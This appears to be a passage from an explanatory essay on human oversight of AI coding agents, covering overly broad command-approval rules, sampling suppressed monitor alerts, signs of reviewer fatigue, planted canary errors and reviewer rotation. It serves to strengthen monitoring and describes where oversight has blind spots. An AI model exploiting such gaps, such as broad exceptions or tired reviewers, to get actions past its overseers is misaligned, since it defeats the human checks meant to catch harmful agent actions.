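Users of coding agents create similar blind spots when they make exceptions to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python. A user may write such a rule after approving a few harmless scripts, but a Python program can also delete or upload files. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad, so it still checks those commands.

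An exception should therefore be as narrow as the cases that justified it. It might cover one folder and one type of command, and expire after a month unless somebody renews it. Asking the overseer to choose between "false alarm", "real but harmless" and "no time to check" would keep hurried dismissals out of the training data. The monitor can still send a small random share of the alerts it has learned to suppress. Suppose 1,000 alerts a month match the exception, five of them are real, and the monitor sends a random 5% of the 1,000. The chance that the overseer sees at least one real case is 23% in the first month and 95% over a year. Sampling at this rate is too slow to prevent those five failures, but it would eventually reveal that the exception is wrong.

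### Detecting and preventing tired reviews

These methods control what reaches a reviewer, but a company also needs to know whether the reviews are still any good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several signs of a reviewer whose attention is failing:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Complicated cases take no longer than simple ones.
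- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A reviewer may be quicker after seeing hundreds of similar alerts, and may disagree less often because the agent has improved. To tell skill from fatigue, a company has to know whether the reviewer's decisions are correct.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers' judgment with *canaries*, which are known errors that the company plants among the real cases. If a reviewer misses them, the company can respond with a break, a change of task or more training. The test alerts described earlier check only whether a page arrives, not whether the person who receives it judges it correctly.

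A single missed canary is weak evidence that a reviewer's detection rate has fallen. If a reviewer who normally catches 90% of canaries sees five in each shift, they will miss at least one in 41% of shifts, but three or more in fewer than 1%. If their detection rate falls to 50%, they will miss three or more in half of all shifts. The company could therefore act when a reviewer misses three in a shift, and combine results from several shifts to detect a smaller decline.

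Canaries also have to be difficult enough. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) analysed records from people who had labelled simple images and found nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed the attention checks. A reviewer whose accuracy has fallen may similarly still catch a planted alert about an agent erasing an entire server. A better canary would resemble the virtual-machine case, in which the command is routine and only the target is wrong.

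The results could help decide who gets the next alert. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses a person's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to rely on that person or on a model. It doesn't assume a fixed pattern of fatigue, so it can also adjust when someone recovers after lunch. In tests with simulated people, some based on real labellers' records, it made better use of people than a system that treated their accuracy as constant. To assign alerts, the system would need quick feedback on whether each decision was right. Canaries could provide this because their answers are known at once, whereas real cases may take weeks to settle.

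Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. Turan's model gives a rough estimate of the possible benefit. If one person with a capacity of 25 reviews 125 alerts, and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, that person misses roughly half of the dangerous ones. Two people who share the alerts miss about 23%, and five people who take 25 each miss none. These figures exaggerate the benefit because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Changing reviewers can also cause mistakes if the new person doesn't know what the agent has been doing, so the handover should include any open alerts and the reasons for recent dismissals.

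The proposals have not yet been tested together on people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use review times and missed canaries to judge performance, which would give reviewers a reason to improve those numbers without reviewing more carefully. Someone who knows that short reviews look bad can leave an alert open while doing something else. Someone who fears missing a canary can report every doubtful alert as real, which would catch all the planted errors but stop a lot of harmless work. A company can detect over-reporting by also planting harmless cases and counting how many the reviewer stops.
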